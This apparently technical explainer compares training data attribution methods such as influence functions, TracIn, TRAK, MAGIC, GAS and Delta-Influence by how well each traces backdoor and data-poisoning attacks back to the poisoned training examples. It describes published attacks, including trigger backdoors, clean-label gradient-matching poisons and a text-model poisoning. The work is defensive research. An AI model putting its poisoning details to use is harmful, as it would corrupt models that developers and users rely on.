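Adding a clean example with the label 1 to the ridge regression, alongside the 50 poisons, shows how this can affect a ranking. The new example has a value of 1 on a feature of its own and 0.085 on the trigger feature, like a picture that happens to be slightly bright where the attacker puts a white square.

The fitted weights are about 0.981 for the trigger and 0.458 for the other feature. The model predicts 0.981 for each poisoned example (an error of 0.019) and 0.542 for the clean example (an error of 0.458). The query is an input that contains only the trigger, and f is the model's output.

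| Score | Each poison | Clean example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Influence function | 0.00037 | 0.00038 |
| Exact drop after deleting it and refitting | 0.00038 | 0.00076 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 1 | 0.085 |

The gradient dot product multiplies each example's error by its value on the trigger feature. The clean example has less than a tenth as much of the trigger as a poison, but its error is about 24 times as large, so it scores twice as high as any poison. Gradient-based scores rate an example as unimportant once the model fits it well (the *low-loss penalty*), and a model with a successful backdoor fits its poisons very well. Using the inverse Hessian makes the scores almost equal, but the clean example still ranks first.

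Deleting the clean example does lower the output more than deleting one poison, so a better approximation would not help. Deleting all 50 poisons lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.04, but none of these single-example scores measures that. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that attribution methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, not only because they approximate badly. They tested this on a simple clothing-image classifier for which they could calculate those quantities accurately. The ranking by the effect of one training step was almost uncorrelated with the inverse-Hessian ranking. Using one of the model's raw output scores for the query instead of the loss also changed the order considerably.

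Cosine similarity ranks the poisons first because it divides each gradient by its length, which removes the effect of the error's size. With the same normalisation, the influence function also ranks them first, scoring each poison 1 and the clean example about 0.008. Using an early checkpoint would also help. Before training, when both weights are zero, the model's error is 1 on every example, and the plain dot product is 1 for each poison and 0.085 for the clean example.

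Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, also found normalisation useful. They checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. The average across their experiments was 99.6% for gradient cosine, 70.1% for the gradient dot product and 37.2% for the influence function. This test measures whether an explanation looks sensible to a user, not whether deleting the example would change the prediction. One weakness of cosine similarity is that it gives the same score to an example that barely moved the model and to one that moved it far in the same direction.

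### Representation similarity

*Representation similarity* runs the query and each training example through the trained model, records the activations of an internal layer (often the last one before the output), and compares them, usually by cosine similarity. It uses no gradients and needs only one forward pass per example, and an investigator can store the activations for later queries.

In the ridge example, the inputs serve as the representation, so the scores are again 1 and 0.085. Li and colleagues show that a dot product of representations equals the effect of an artificial training step that ignores both the example's label and how well the model already fits it. The method therefore does not penalize low-loss examples, but it also cannot distinguish a picture with the attacker's label from the same picture with the correct one, unless training has made the model represent them differently.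 A high score shows that the model treats the example and the query alike, and a clean example on the same subject may score as high as the poison that caused the behaviour.

### TRAK's random projections

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning as the influence function but reduces the size of the problem. It approximates the network near its final weights with a linear model that takes each example's gradient as input. For a classifier, this model is a logistic regression, and statisticians already have a formula for the effect of deleting one example from it.

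The gradients have as many entries as the model has weights, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix. Every entry in the shorter list is a random weighted sum of all the original entries, and dot products between gradients stay approximately the same. For a model with 10 million weights and 50,000 training examples, the full gradients contain 500 billion numbers. Projecting each to 4,000 entries leaves 200 million. Write φ for a projected gradient, Φ for the table of all the projected training gradients, and p for the probability the model gives to z's training label. The score from one model is

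φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p)

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is only 4,000 by 4,000 in this case. The factor 1 − p brings back the low-loss penalty, so a poison that the model fits with a probability of 0.99 keeps only 1% of its score. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that if the projection keeps too few dimensions, truly influential examples may score no higher than unrelated ones.

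Park and colleagues average over several models and set small scores to zero. They train each model on a different random subset of the data, partly to handle duplicated examples better, since each subset omits some of the copies.

### Retraining as the reference

Retraining methods need no Hessian and work for any kind of model. *Leave-one-out* deletes one example, retrains and records the change in the model's loss on the query. For n examples, this takes n + 1 trained models. It takes more if training is random, because two models trained on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one example, and halving the error of an average takes four times as many runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a method by Feldman and Zhang that takes less compute because each model provides evidence about every training example. They train many models on random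 subsets and compare the average loss of the models trained with an example to that of the models trained without it.

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) fits a regression to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the training data. Each model supplies one row, with a 1 for every training example in its subset and a 0 for every other example. The regression predicts the model's output on the query from this row, and an example's coefficient is its score. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero.

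*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. At 17 seconds per model, that takes about 59 days on one graphics processor. The models can be reused, so each new query requires only running them on it and fitting another regression. TRAK gives comparably accurate predictions on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

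Smaller subsets also reduce masking, because each contains fewer copies of the poison. In the ridge example, adding a sixth poison to a subset with five raises the trigger's weight by 0.024, while adding the clean example raises it by only 0.007. With 25 poisons, about the number in a random half, the two effects are nearly equal, at 0.0014 and 0.0015. Subset size can therefore affect whether a datamodel ranks the poisons first.

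Ilyas and colleagues also used their scores to look for small sets of training images that determine a prediction. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the model misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for it, or 0.4% of the training data. Nobody had poisoned these images, so the small sets were not evidence of an attack, just as the households in the microcredit trial were not.

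### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly for a single training run. It fixes everything random, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on how much weight each training example gets. It then differentiates the model's output on the query with respect to these weights, through the whole run. This needs neither a converged model nor an inverse Hessian.

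The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the query's output at the final weights. At each step, it records how extra weight on each example in that batch would have changed the output, then works out how the output depends on the model's state before the step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions from all the steps. The calculation needs the model's state at every step, but storing them all would take too much memory, so the underlying algorithm rebuilds each state by rerunning training from the last checkpoint saved before it (*GUILD*, 2026).

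One MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC repeats the whole calculation for each new query, so a hundred queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra compute for more queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) studies ways to recover the scores for many queries at once. For a large language model, even one query would take a prohibitive three to five times the compute of pretraining. Ilyas and Engstrom's largest test was on fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters.

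Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and standard training often does not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest running a few hundred ordinary steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. Poison that the model saw only during those steps would get no score.

MAGIC removes the error in approximating the derivative, but it still predicts a group's effect by adding up single-example scores. In the ridge example, even exact derivatives rank the clean example first, and their sum over the 50 poisons greatly underestimates the effect of deleting them all.

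All these methods need the training data. They differ in what else an investigator must have:

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Final model only | One forward pass per training example |
| Gradient dot product or cosine | Final model only | One gradient per training example |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final model only | One curvature fit, then one gradient per training example |
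| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Several retrained models, or checkpoints from one run | One gradient per training example for each model |
| MAGIC | A repeatable training run with checkpoints | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |
| Leave-one-out | Many retrainings | n + 1 models, and more if training is random |
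| Datamodels | Many retrainings | 300,000 models for CIFAR-10 at half-size subsets |

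## How accurate are attribution scores in deep networks?

A researcher can check an attribution score by deleting the training example, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in its output with the predicted change. Researchers usually summarize the agreement across examples with a *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 when the predicted and actual changes rank the examples in the same order, about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Influence functions do well on this test for simple convex models such as logistic regression. Koh and Liang also got good agreement on an image network with only 2,600 parameters, but early results for larger networks were much worse.

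### The fragility studies

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested influence functions on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, which is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably in a network eight layers deep.

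They then tried standard image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores and deleted each in turn. Instead of retraining from scratch, they continued from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, where the "hardest" test image is the one with the highest loss:

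| Network | MNIST, hardest image | MNIST, median image | CIFAR-10, hardest image | CIFAR-10, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Training without weight decay lowered the small network's correlation from 0.87 to 0.35 but raised ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69. Correlations also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network alone. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But the reference was unreliable there too, because training the original model slightly longer on all the data changed the loss on one of those images by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect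 of deleting a single photograph.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. In larger image networks the correlation did fall sharply with size, but they suspect the checking procedure is at fault. When they continued training a digit classifier without one example, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests the model had left the minimum that the influence function describes. They also object to Spearman correlation, showing that it can be about 0.85 whether the predicted changes are close to the real ones or far off. This matters less for finding poison, since a developer working down a ranked list needs the examples in the right order, not the exact size of each effect. Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests are no evidence that influence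 functions are inaccurate, though by the same reasoning such tests can't show that they are accurate either.

### What influence functions approximate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured the sources of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. Some of it is approximation error, because influence functions extrapolate linearly and the software only roughly solves for the inverse Hessian. The rest arises because retraining differs from the operation the formula describes. Retraining from scratch may end in a different minimum, while a damped influence function describes weights near the current ones. Most training also stops before convergence, so a model trained further without one example changes partly because it has trained for longer. In the paper's experiments, these differences accounted for most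 of the mismatch, and the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

They therefore defined a target that influence functions do approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained weights θˢ and looks for new weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f is the model's output and D measures how far it has moved from the original output on each training example. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example z, with ε = 1/n for a deletion, and the last term is the damping. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, and computed the Spearman correlation of the influence estimates with three references:

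| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* also attributes influence functions' failure to predict retraining well to assumptions that don't hold in modern networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted the new target for language models.

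Bae and colleagues argue that this target is good enough for many practical uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to backdoors because its first term holds the model's outputs on the training data in place, including those on the other 49 poisons. Removing the backdoor would mean changing all of those outputs. An influence function can therefore approximate the target very well and still describe only models that keep the backdoor.

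### Randomness between training runs

Training uses random initial weights and random batches, so the same data can produce different models with different attribution scores. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this variation in small classifiers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and As from Bs, on about 1,000 and 800 images respectively. Changing only the initial weights drastically reordered some of the rankings. For the digits, the Spearman correlation between the scores from two models was 0.01 for influence functions, 0.83 for TracIn with checkpoints and 0.87 for gradient cosine. It was 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining, so the reference for judging the other methods was about as unstable as the least stable of them.

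K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many models. When they compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 models, the agreement for TracIn on the digits rose from 0.75 to 0.94. Agreement for leave-one-out rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and for influence functions it stayed near zero.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of deleting an example stands out from this noise. They used 150 MNIST training images from three classes and 500 from CIFAR-10. They ran training ten times with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the chance of seeing an average effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. When no effect exists, p-values should average about 0.5.

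With different initial weights, the average p-value for leave-one-out was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the batches lowered these to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger models were noisier. In a similar test on the digits, the average rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.79 for a vision transformer. A few pairs had stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only for those.

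Attribution scores can be stable without being accurate. Gradient cosine's scores were stable on digits (average p-value 0.003), though the real effects of retraining were mostly noise. In the same setting, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining.

Redundant poisons make the noise problem worse. In the ridge regression with 50 identical poisons, deleting one lowers the output by 0.0004. Suppose a neural network behaved the same way and its output varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. For the effect of one poison to equal two standard errors, an investigator would need about 20,000 training runs with it and 20,000 without it. Deleting all 50 lowers the output by 0.98, which an investigator could detect by comparing one run with the poisons to one run without them.

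### Attribution over a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence in a way that accounts for the randomness of training. It treats a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, from which each training run draws one model. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without that example. An investigator can compare the distributions' averages, variances or whole shapes, and the choice can change how examples rank. In a small regression, deleting one point moved the average prediction most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

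This definition gives influence functions a better foundation, because it no longer requires the loss to have a single minimum. Suppose training gives z slightly less weight, and let r be the resulting shift in the model's weights, per unit of weight taken away. Leaving out constants and averaging over the random batches, each training step of size η changes r to

r − ηHr + ηg

where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient of the loss on z, both at the current weights. The term ηg is the push that z would have given the model. The term −ηHr is the pull of the training data back towards the nearest minimum. The shift stops growing when the two balance, which happens when Hr = g, or r = H⁻¹g. This is the influence function again, and the argument works at whichever minimum the run happens to reach.

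Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for training runs that settle in a local minimum, if training lasts long enough and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The formula cannot determine r in directions where the loss is flat, but in their regression test those directions hardly affected the output. An investigator can therefore train several models, shift each one by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as approximate samples of the models that training without z would produce.

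They also reinterpret the failed comparisons with leave-one-out. In their test, predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated for individual runs, but the averages over many random seeds agreed closely. Those predictions came from differentiating through the training run, which takes more compute than an ordinary influence function. Nguyen and colleagues found no agreement between averages, perhaps because each of their averages covered only ten runs.

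Averaging also helped in practice when Mlodozeniec and colleagues deleted the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions rated most harmful. Accuracy improved more with ratings averaged over ten models than with ratings from one. Their theory, however, covers only slight changes in how heavily the data is weighted.

### Groups of examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influences on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups contained similar examples, chosen to try to make the approximation fail. The predicted effects were often much too small, as in the ridge regression, but they ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Some of this agreement may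 reflect the range of group sizes, since removing 25% of the data usually matters more than removing 0.25%. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the relationship does not hold, so the result cannot be assumed for other datasets.

They predicted the size of an effect more accurately with a single *Newton step*, which uses the same gradients as the influence function but recalculates the curvature without the group. In the ridge regression, the gradients of the 50 poisons add up to 50/51. Without the poisons, the curvature along the trigger's weight is just 1, from the penalty. The Newton step therefore predicts a drop of 50/51 (about 0.98), which is exactly right, while the summed influences predict 0.019. But the investigator needs a new inverse matrix for every candidate group and must already have guessed the right group.

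Neural networks add further error. When Bae and colleagues removed growing shares of a digit classifier's training data, the error from linear extrapolation rose sharply, and the model became more likely to end up in a different minimum.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test attribution by deleting random sets of examples instead of single ones. The *linear datamodeling score* is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained without different random subsets, averaged over test examples. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom reported that MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 when they dropped a random 1% of the images. The best older methods scored about 0.25. On a Gemma-2B language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

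The comparison favours MAGIC because all randomness was fixed and the task was to predict the outcome of one particular run. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average behaviour over runs. MAGIC's accuracy also declines with larger deletions, such as 20% of the data, because it too extrapolates linearly. Still, its results show that the influence function can predict the effects of small random deletions almost perfectly in a large non-convex model, if there is enough compute to calculate it exactly. Much of the earlier inaccuracy therefore came from approximating the derivative and from randomness in training.

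Methods that need less compute have improved too. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduced ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC approximation and refines it over several hundred iterations. In many settings, this refinement substantially raised the linear datamodeling score, most of all for convolutional image networks, and made averaging over several models more effective. The experiments also showed that directions of low curvature are important for good scores.

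That finding may matter for backdoors, because rare triggers tend to produce low curvature. In a linear model with 50 poisons among a million examples, the average loss has a curvature of about 0.00005 along the trigger's weight. A damping of 0.01 raises this to 0.01005, which makes every poison's influence about 200 times smaller. The same damping hardly affects a feature that half of the examples share, where the curvature is 0.5. Heavy damping can therefore push poisons down the ranking when a query contains both the trigger and ordinary features.

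### Predicting retraining and ranking poison

A method can predict the results of retraining accurately and still rank poisons badly. In the ridge regression, even the exact effects of deletion ranked a clean example above all 50 poisons. Tests with random deletions would not reveal this problem. If someone planted 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, deleting a random 1% of the images would remove 0.5 poisons on average, and the chance of removing all 50 is about one in 10¹⁰⁰. MAGIC's score of 0.96 is therefore no evidence that it could predict when deleting examples would remove a backdoor.

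Correlations over single examples have a similar weakness. Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned and have the largest true effects. If a method ranks all 250 last but orders the rest perfectly, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.9985. A method that ranks the 250 first and shuffles the rest finds every poisoned document with no false positives, but its correlation is below 0.001.

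In K and Søgaard's experiments, influence functions picked out poisoned digits even though their scores had been almost uncorrelated between seeds. K and Søgaard added a trigger to 100 images of the digit 0, relabelled them as 1, and trained 20 models on the resulting data. For test images with the trigger, they compared the average score of the poisoned training images with the averages for clean 0s and clean 1s. Every method gave the poisoned images the highest average. When they repeated the attack on letters, only TracIn and gradient cosine succeeded. Representer point selection, which multiplies the similarity of two examples' last-layer activations by a measure of the model's error on the training example, failed on the letters even though it had been among the most stable methods.

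This test was easy in some respects because a tenth of the digit images were poisoned. Also, a high average score for the poisoned group does not guarantee that each poisoned image ranks above the clean ones.

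## Given one bad output, can attribution find the poison in an image classifier?

A developer with one misclassified picture wants a ranked list of training images with the poisoned ones near the top. K and Søgaard compared only average scores for groups of images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, measured the ranking itself. They began with a crude attack that any method should catch.

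### Zeros among frogs and airplanes

They trained small networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST to the airplane class. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them called every new zero an airplane. The 150 images were therefore clearly responsible for that behaviour. The query was a new zero, and a good method should have ranked the 150 training zeros first. These are the AUPRCs, averaged over 30 networks:

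| Method | Original score | Gradients scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer point selection | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn, following individual steps | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracIn, using checkpoints | 0.309 | 0.977 |

A random ranking would score about 0.015, so influence functions did only slightly better than chance. The images they ranked highest were frogs, which belong to the wrong class.

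As in the ridge regression, the scores may be right about single deletions, since deleting one zero out of 150 would probably change very little. But the test is to find the group of images that caused the behaviour.

### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the failure to how well the networks had learned the zeros. A zero looks nothing like a frog, so a network quickly becomes very confident in classifying the zeros. During most of training, the median loss was several orders of magnitude lower on the zeros than on the photographs.

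Gradient-based scores depend on this loss. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of two factors:

∇L(z, θ) = (∂L/∂a) · ∇a(z, θ)

Here a is the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability. The first factor measures how much the loss still depends on that output, and the second measures how the weights affect it. For a two-class model with the usual logistic loss, the first factor has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's training label. If p is 0.9999 for a poison and 0.9 for an ordinary photograph, the factors are 0.0001 and 0.1. The photograph then outranks the poison unless the poison's match to the query is otherwise 1,000 times stronger.

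Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for models with a single output and common losses such as the logistic and squared losses, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller first factor. The relationship generally holds with several classes too, but there are exceptions.

Poisoned examples are especially prone to this penalty because they resemble one another, so each one helps the model fit the rest, as in the ridge regression.

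The penalty also explains why the two versions of TracIn beat the other methods. Influence functions and representer point selection look only at the final weights, when the loss on the zeros is tiny. TracIn also looks at earlier weights, from when the network was still learning the zeros. The step-by-step version did worse than the checkpoint version, though in theory it should be more faithful. This is because the checkpoint version scores every example at the same points in training, while the step-by-step version scores each example only at the steps that used it. In the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical zeros could get very different step-by-step scores depending on which batch each was in.

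### Scaling gradients to unit length

The remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call *renormalization*. Applied to checkpoint TracIn, it gives a score called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

GAS(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z, θᵢ), ∇L(q, θᵢ))

This is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training example z and the query q, weighted by the learning rate ηᵢ and summed over checkpoints. It raised the AUPRC on the zeros from 0.309 to 0.977. Scaling the query's gradient matters too, because that gradient is largest at checkpoints where the model had not yet settled on its final answer, and the sum would otherwise depend mostly on those checkpoints.

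A second version, GAS-L, scales each layer's part of the gradient separately. In two-class CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the weights but produced more than half the magnitude of the attacked input's gradient. Without this scaling, evidence in the other layers would hardly affect the score.

Because cosine similarity ignores how much an example changed the weights, it might pick out images that had no effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd checked this on clean data. They chose test images that models sometimes misclassified, deleted up to 30% of the training set in the order each method ranked it, and retrained 20 models each time. If a ranking is good, deleting the top images should make the model misclassify the test image more often. Every renormalized score did at least as well on average as its original version, whatever share of the data they deleted.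 Examples with small gradients can therefore have a large effect as a group.

### Four published attacks

The zeros were a deliberately easy case, so Hammoudeh and Lowd next tried four published attacks, two of them outside vision.

The speech backdoor uses about 3,000 recordings of spoken digits. A short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify the digit as the next one up. The image backdoor uses two-class CIFAR-10 problems, with one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern as the trigger.

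The other two attacks have no trigger and each aim at a single input. The text attack makes a model with 125 million parameters misjudge whether one film review is positive. In the clean-label image attack, the attacker slightly alters 50 correctly labelled pictures so that they surround a photograph from another class in the network's internal representation. The network then assigns the photograph to the pictures' class.

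In each case, Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the method one input that they knew was attacked. Averaged over their various class pairs, triggers and reviews, the AUPRCs were:

| Attack | Poison in the training data | Influence functions | TracIn, checkpoints | GAS | GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 recordings (about 1%) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Image backdoor | 150 pictures (1.5%) | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
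| Text, single target | 50 sentences (0.07%) | 0.004 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean-label images, single target | 50 pictures (0.2%) | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Influence functions worked well on speech, where they even beat TracIn, but were nearly useless on the large text model. GAS-L ranked all 50 text poisons above every clean sentence in 79 of 80 trials. But a search for near-copies of the misclassified review might have found many of these poisons without gradients. For example, one target was "a delightful coming-of-age story", and one of its poisons began "a delightful coming rockedof-age".

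The clean-label attack is a fairer test because its poisons look like ordinary photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried Deep k-NN, a screening defence designed for this attack. It flags training images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours in the network's representation. Its AUPRC averaged only 0.09, so knowing one attacked input was a large advantage.

A variant of GAS that used only the starting weights scored 0.83 on the same attack. These weights came from pretraining on other classes, before the network had seen any poison. The score must therefore have reflected the match between poison and target that the attacker had built in, rather than anything that happened during the poisoned training. That match is a useful signal for this kind of attack, but it shows how the poison was made and is only indirect evidence of what the poison did to the model.

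Individual scores varied around these averages. For the one-pixel trigger, GAS scored 0.98 when the attacker wanted cars classified as dogs and 0.74 when the attacker wanted airplanes classified as birds.

### Deleting data until the answer changes

A developer also has to decide how far down the ranking to delete examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each training example's score lies from the median, using a robust measure of spread so that the poisons' extreme scores don't inflate the spread and make the poisons look normal. They delete every example beyond a high cut-off, retrain, and check the attacked input again. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, they recompute the scores, lower the cut-off when necessary, and repeat.

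With GAS, this removed 98% of the speech poisons, 88% of the image-backdoor poisons, nearly all of the text poisons and 65% of the clean-label ones. It deleted at most 0.5% of the clean data on average, and the models' ordinary accuracy hardly changed. For the image backdoor, it deleted about 131 poisoned images and 49 clean ones.

The attack success rate on the chosen input fell to zero in every case, but only because the procedure continues until that happens. The results for other attacked inputs are better evidence that one bad output is enough to remove most of the backdoor. After the procedure had run on one input, the speech backdoor's success rate over all its targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, or to 6.7% with GAS-L.

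However, if the bad output were an ordinary mistake, the procedure would still delete data until the model changed its answer. That change wouldn't prove that the deleted examples were poison, since Ilyas and colleagues could change many predictions with small deletions from clean data. An attacker could also exploit the stopping rule to make a developer throw away good data, and Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on deletions beyond which a person would have to investigate.

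### Delta-Influence

Another approach is to change the query and see which training examples lose their influence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, start from one attacked test picture and assume no knowledge of the attack. The method has four steps:

1. Compute an influence score for every training example, using the attacked picture and the wrong label that the model gave it.
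2. Alter the picture and change its label, so that the query no longer contains the connection the attacker planted. Blurring, for example, could destroy a faint trigger.
3. Compute every score again for the altered query, and subtract the old score from the new one.
4. Repeat this with several alterations, and flag the training examples whose scores drop sharply again and again.

A poisoned example scores high because it connects the trigger with the attacker's label. When the query is altered to have neither, the example's score falls, a drop called *influence collapse*. Clean examples' scores should change much less, because those examples had little to do with that connection. Each training example thus serves as its own baseline. This could help with unusual pictures that have large gradients and score high for almost any query, as long as altering the query leaves their scores nearly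 the same.

Subtracting the scores does not remove the low-loss penalty. Write q for the original query and q′ for the altered one. With an ordinary influence function, and signs chosen so that a high score means an example supports the query's label, the change is

Δ(z) = [∇L(q′) − ∇L(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training example's gradient still multiplies the whole expression. A poison that the model fits almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, so its score can fall only slightly. Scaling that gradient to unit length would address this, and an investigator could combine this scaling with the method.

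According to Li and colleagues, influence methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples responsible. They tested Delta-Influence against five other detection methods on three image attacks and three datasets, with five ways of removing the poison's effect from the model ("unlearning"). They conclude that Delta-Influence gave the best unlearning in every setting, but a method can remove the poison's effect without finding all the planted examples.

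### Planted poison and effective poison

Some of the examples an attacker plants may contribute nothing to the attack. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, call a set of poisons *effective* if the attack succeeds with that set alone and fails without it, even if all the other poisons remain. They looked for the smallest such set among 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It contained about 8% of the poisons when the model was trained from scratch, and about 90% when training adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained model.

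Their explanation is based on how an attacker makes clean-label poison. The attacker changes each picture too slightly for a person to notice, trying to match its gradient to that of the target picture with the wrong label, so that training on either pushes the model the same way. If training updates every weight in the network, the gradient has a huge number of dimensions, and few pictures can be made to match it with such small changes. If training updates only the last layer, the gradient has far fewer dimensions, and most of the pictures can be made to match it.

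Scoring methods by how many planted poisons they find can therefore rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose only 40 of 500 planted poisons are effective. A method that finds exactly those 40 has a recall of only 8%, even though removing them stops the attack, while one that finds the other 460 has a recall of 92% and leaves the attack fully working.

The effective poisons are also hard to find by other means. Yang and colleagues report that deleting the examples with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, removed mostly clean pictures. During training, the effective poisons' gradients moved towards the target's, but each from a different starting point, so they became unlike one another. The ineffective poisons formed larger clusters, so a detector that looks for tight clusters might find mainly those.

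Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-label results are consistent with this, although they did not test for it. When the attacker wanted a frog classified as a deer, deleting 36% of the poisons was enough to correct the prediction. They fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained model, so their setup falls somewhere between the two cases that Yang and colleagues studied.

Low recall is still not acceptable in general. With a stamped trigger, or with gibberish documents like those Souly and colleagues used, the poisons are nearly interchangeable, so there may be no special subset to find. A developer can use the removal test to tell which situation applies.

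The right target also depends on what the developer wants to do next. Removing the effective poisons is enough to repair one model, but to make the dataset safe for other people or trace the attacker, the developer also needs to find the planted pictures that had no effect. Those pictures could still affect another model, since a poison's effect depends on the model and training method as well as the picture.

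### The conditions of these tests

All of these results start from an input that the experimenters attacked themselves. A real developer would see a wrong answer among many ordinary mistakes and would first have to decide whether to investigate it. Hammoudeh and Lowd also counted only successful attacks, which is reasonable here because a failed attack produces no bad output to trace.

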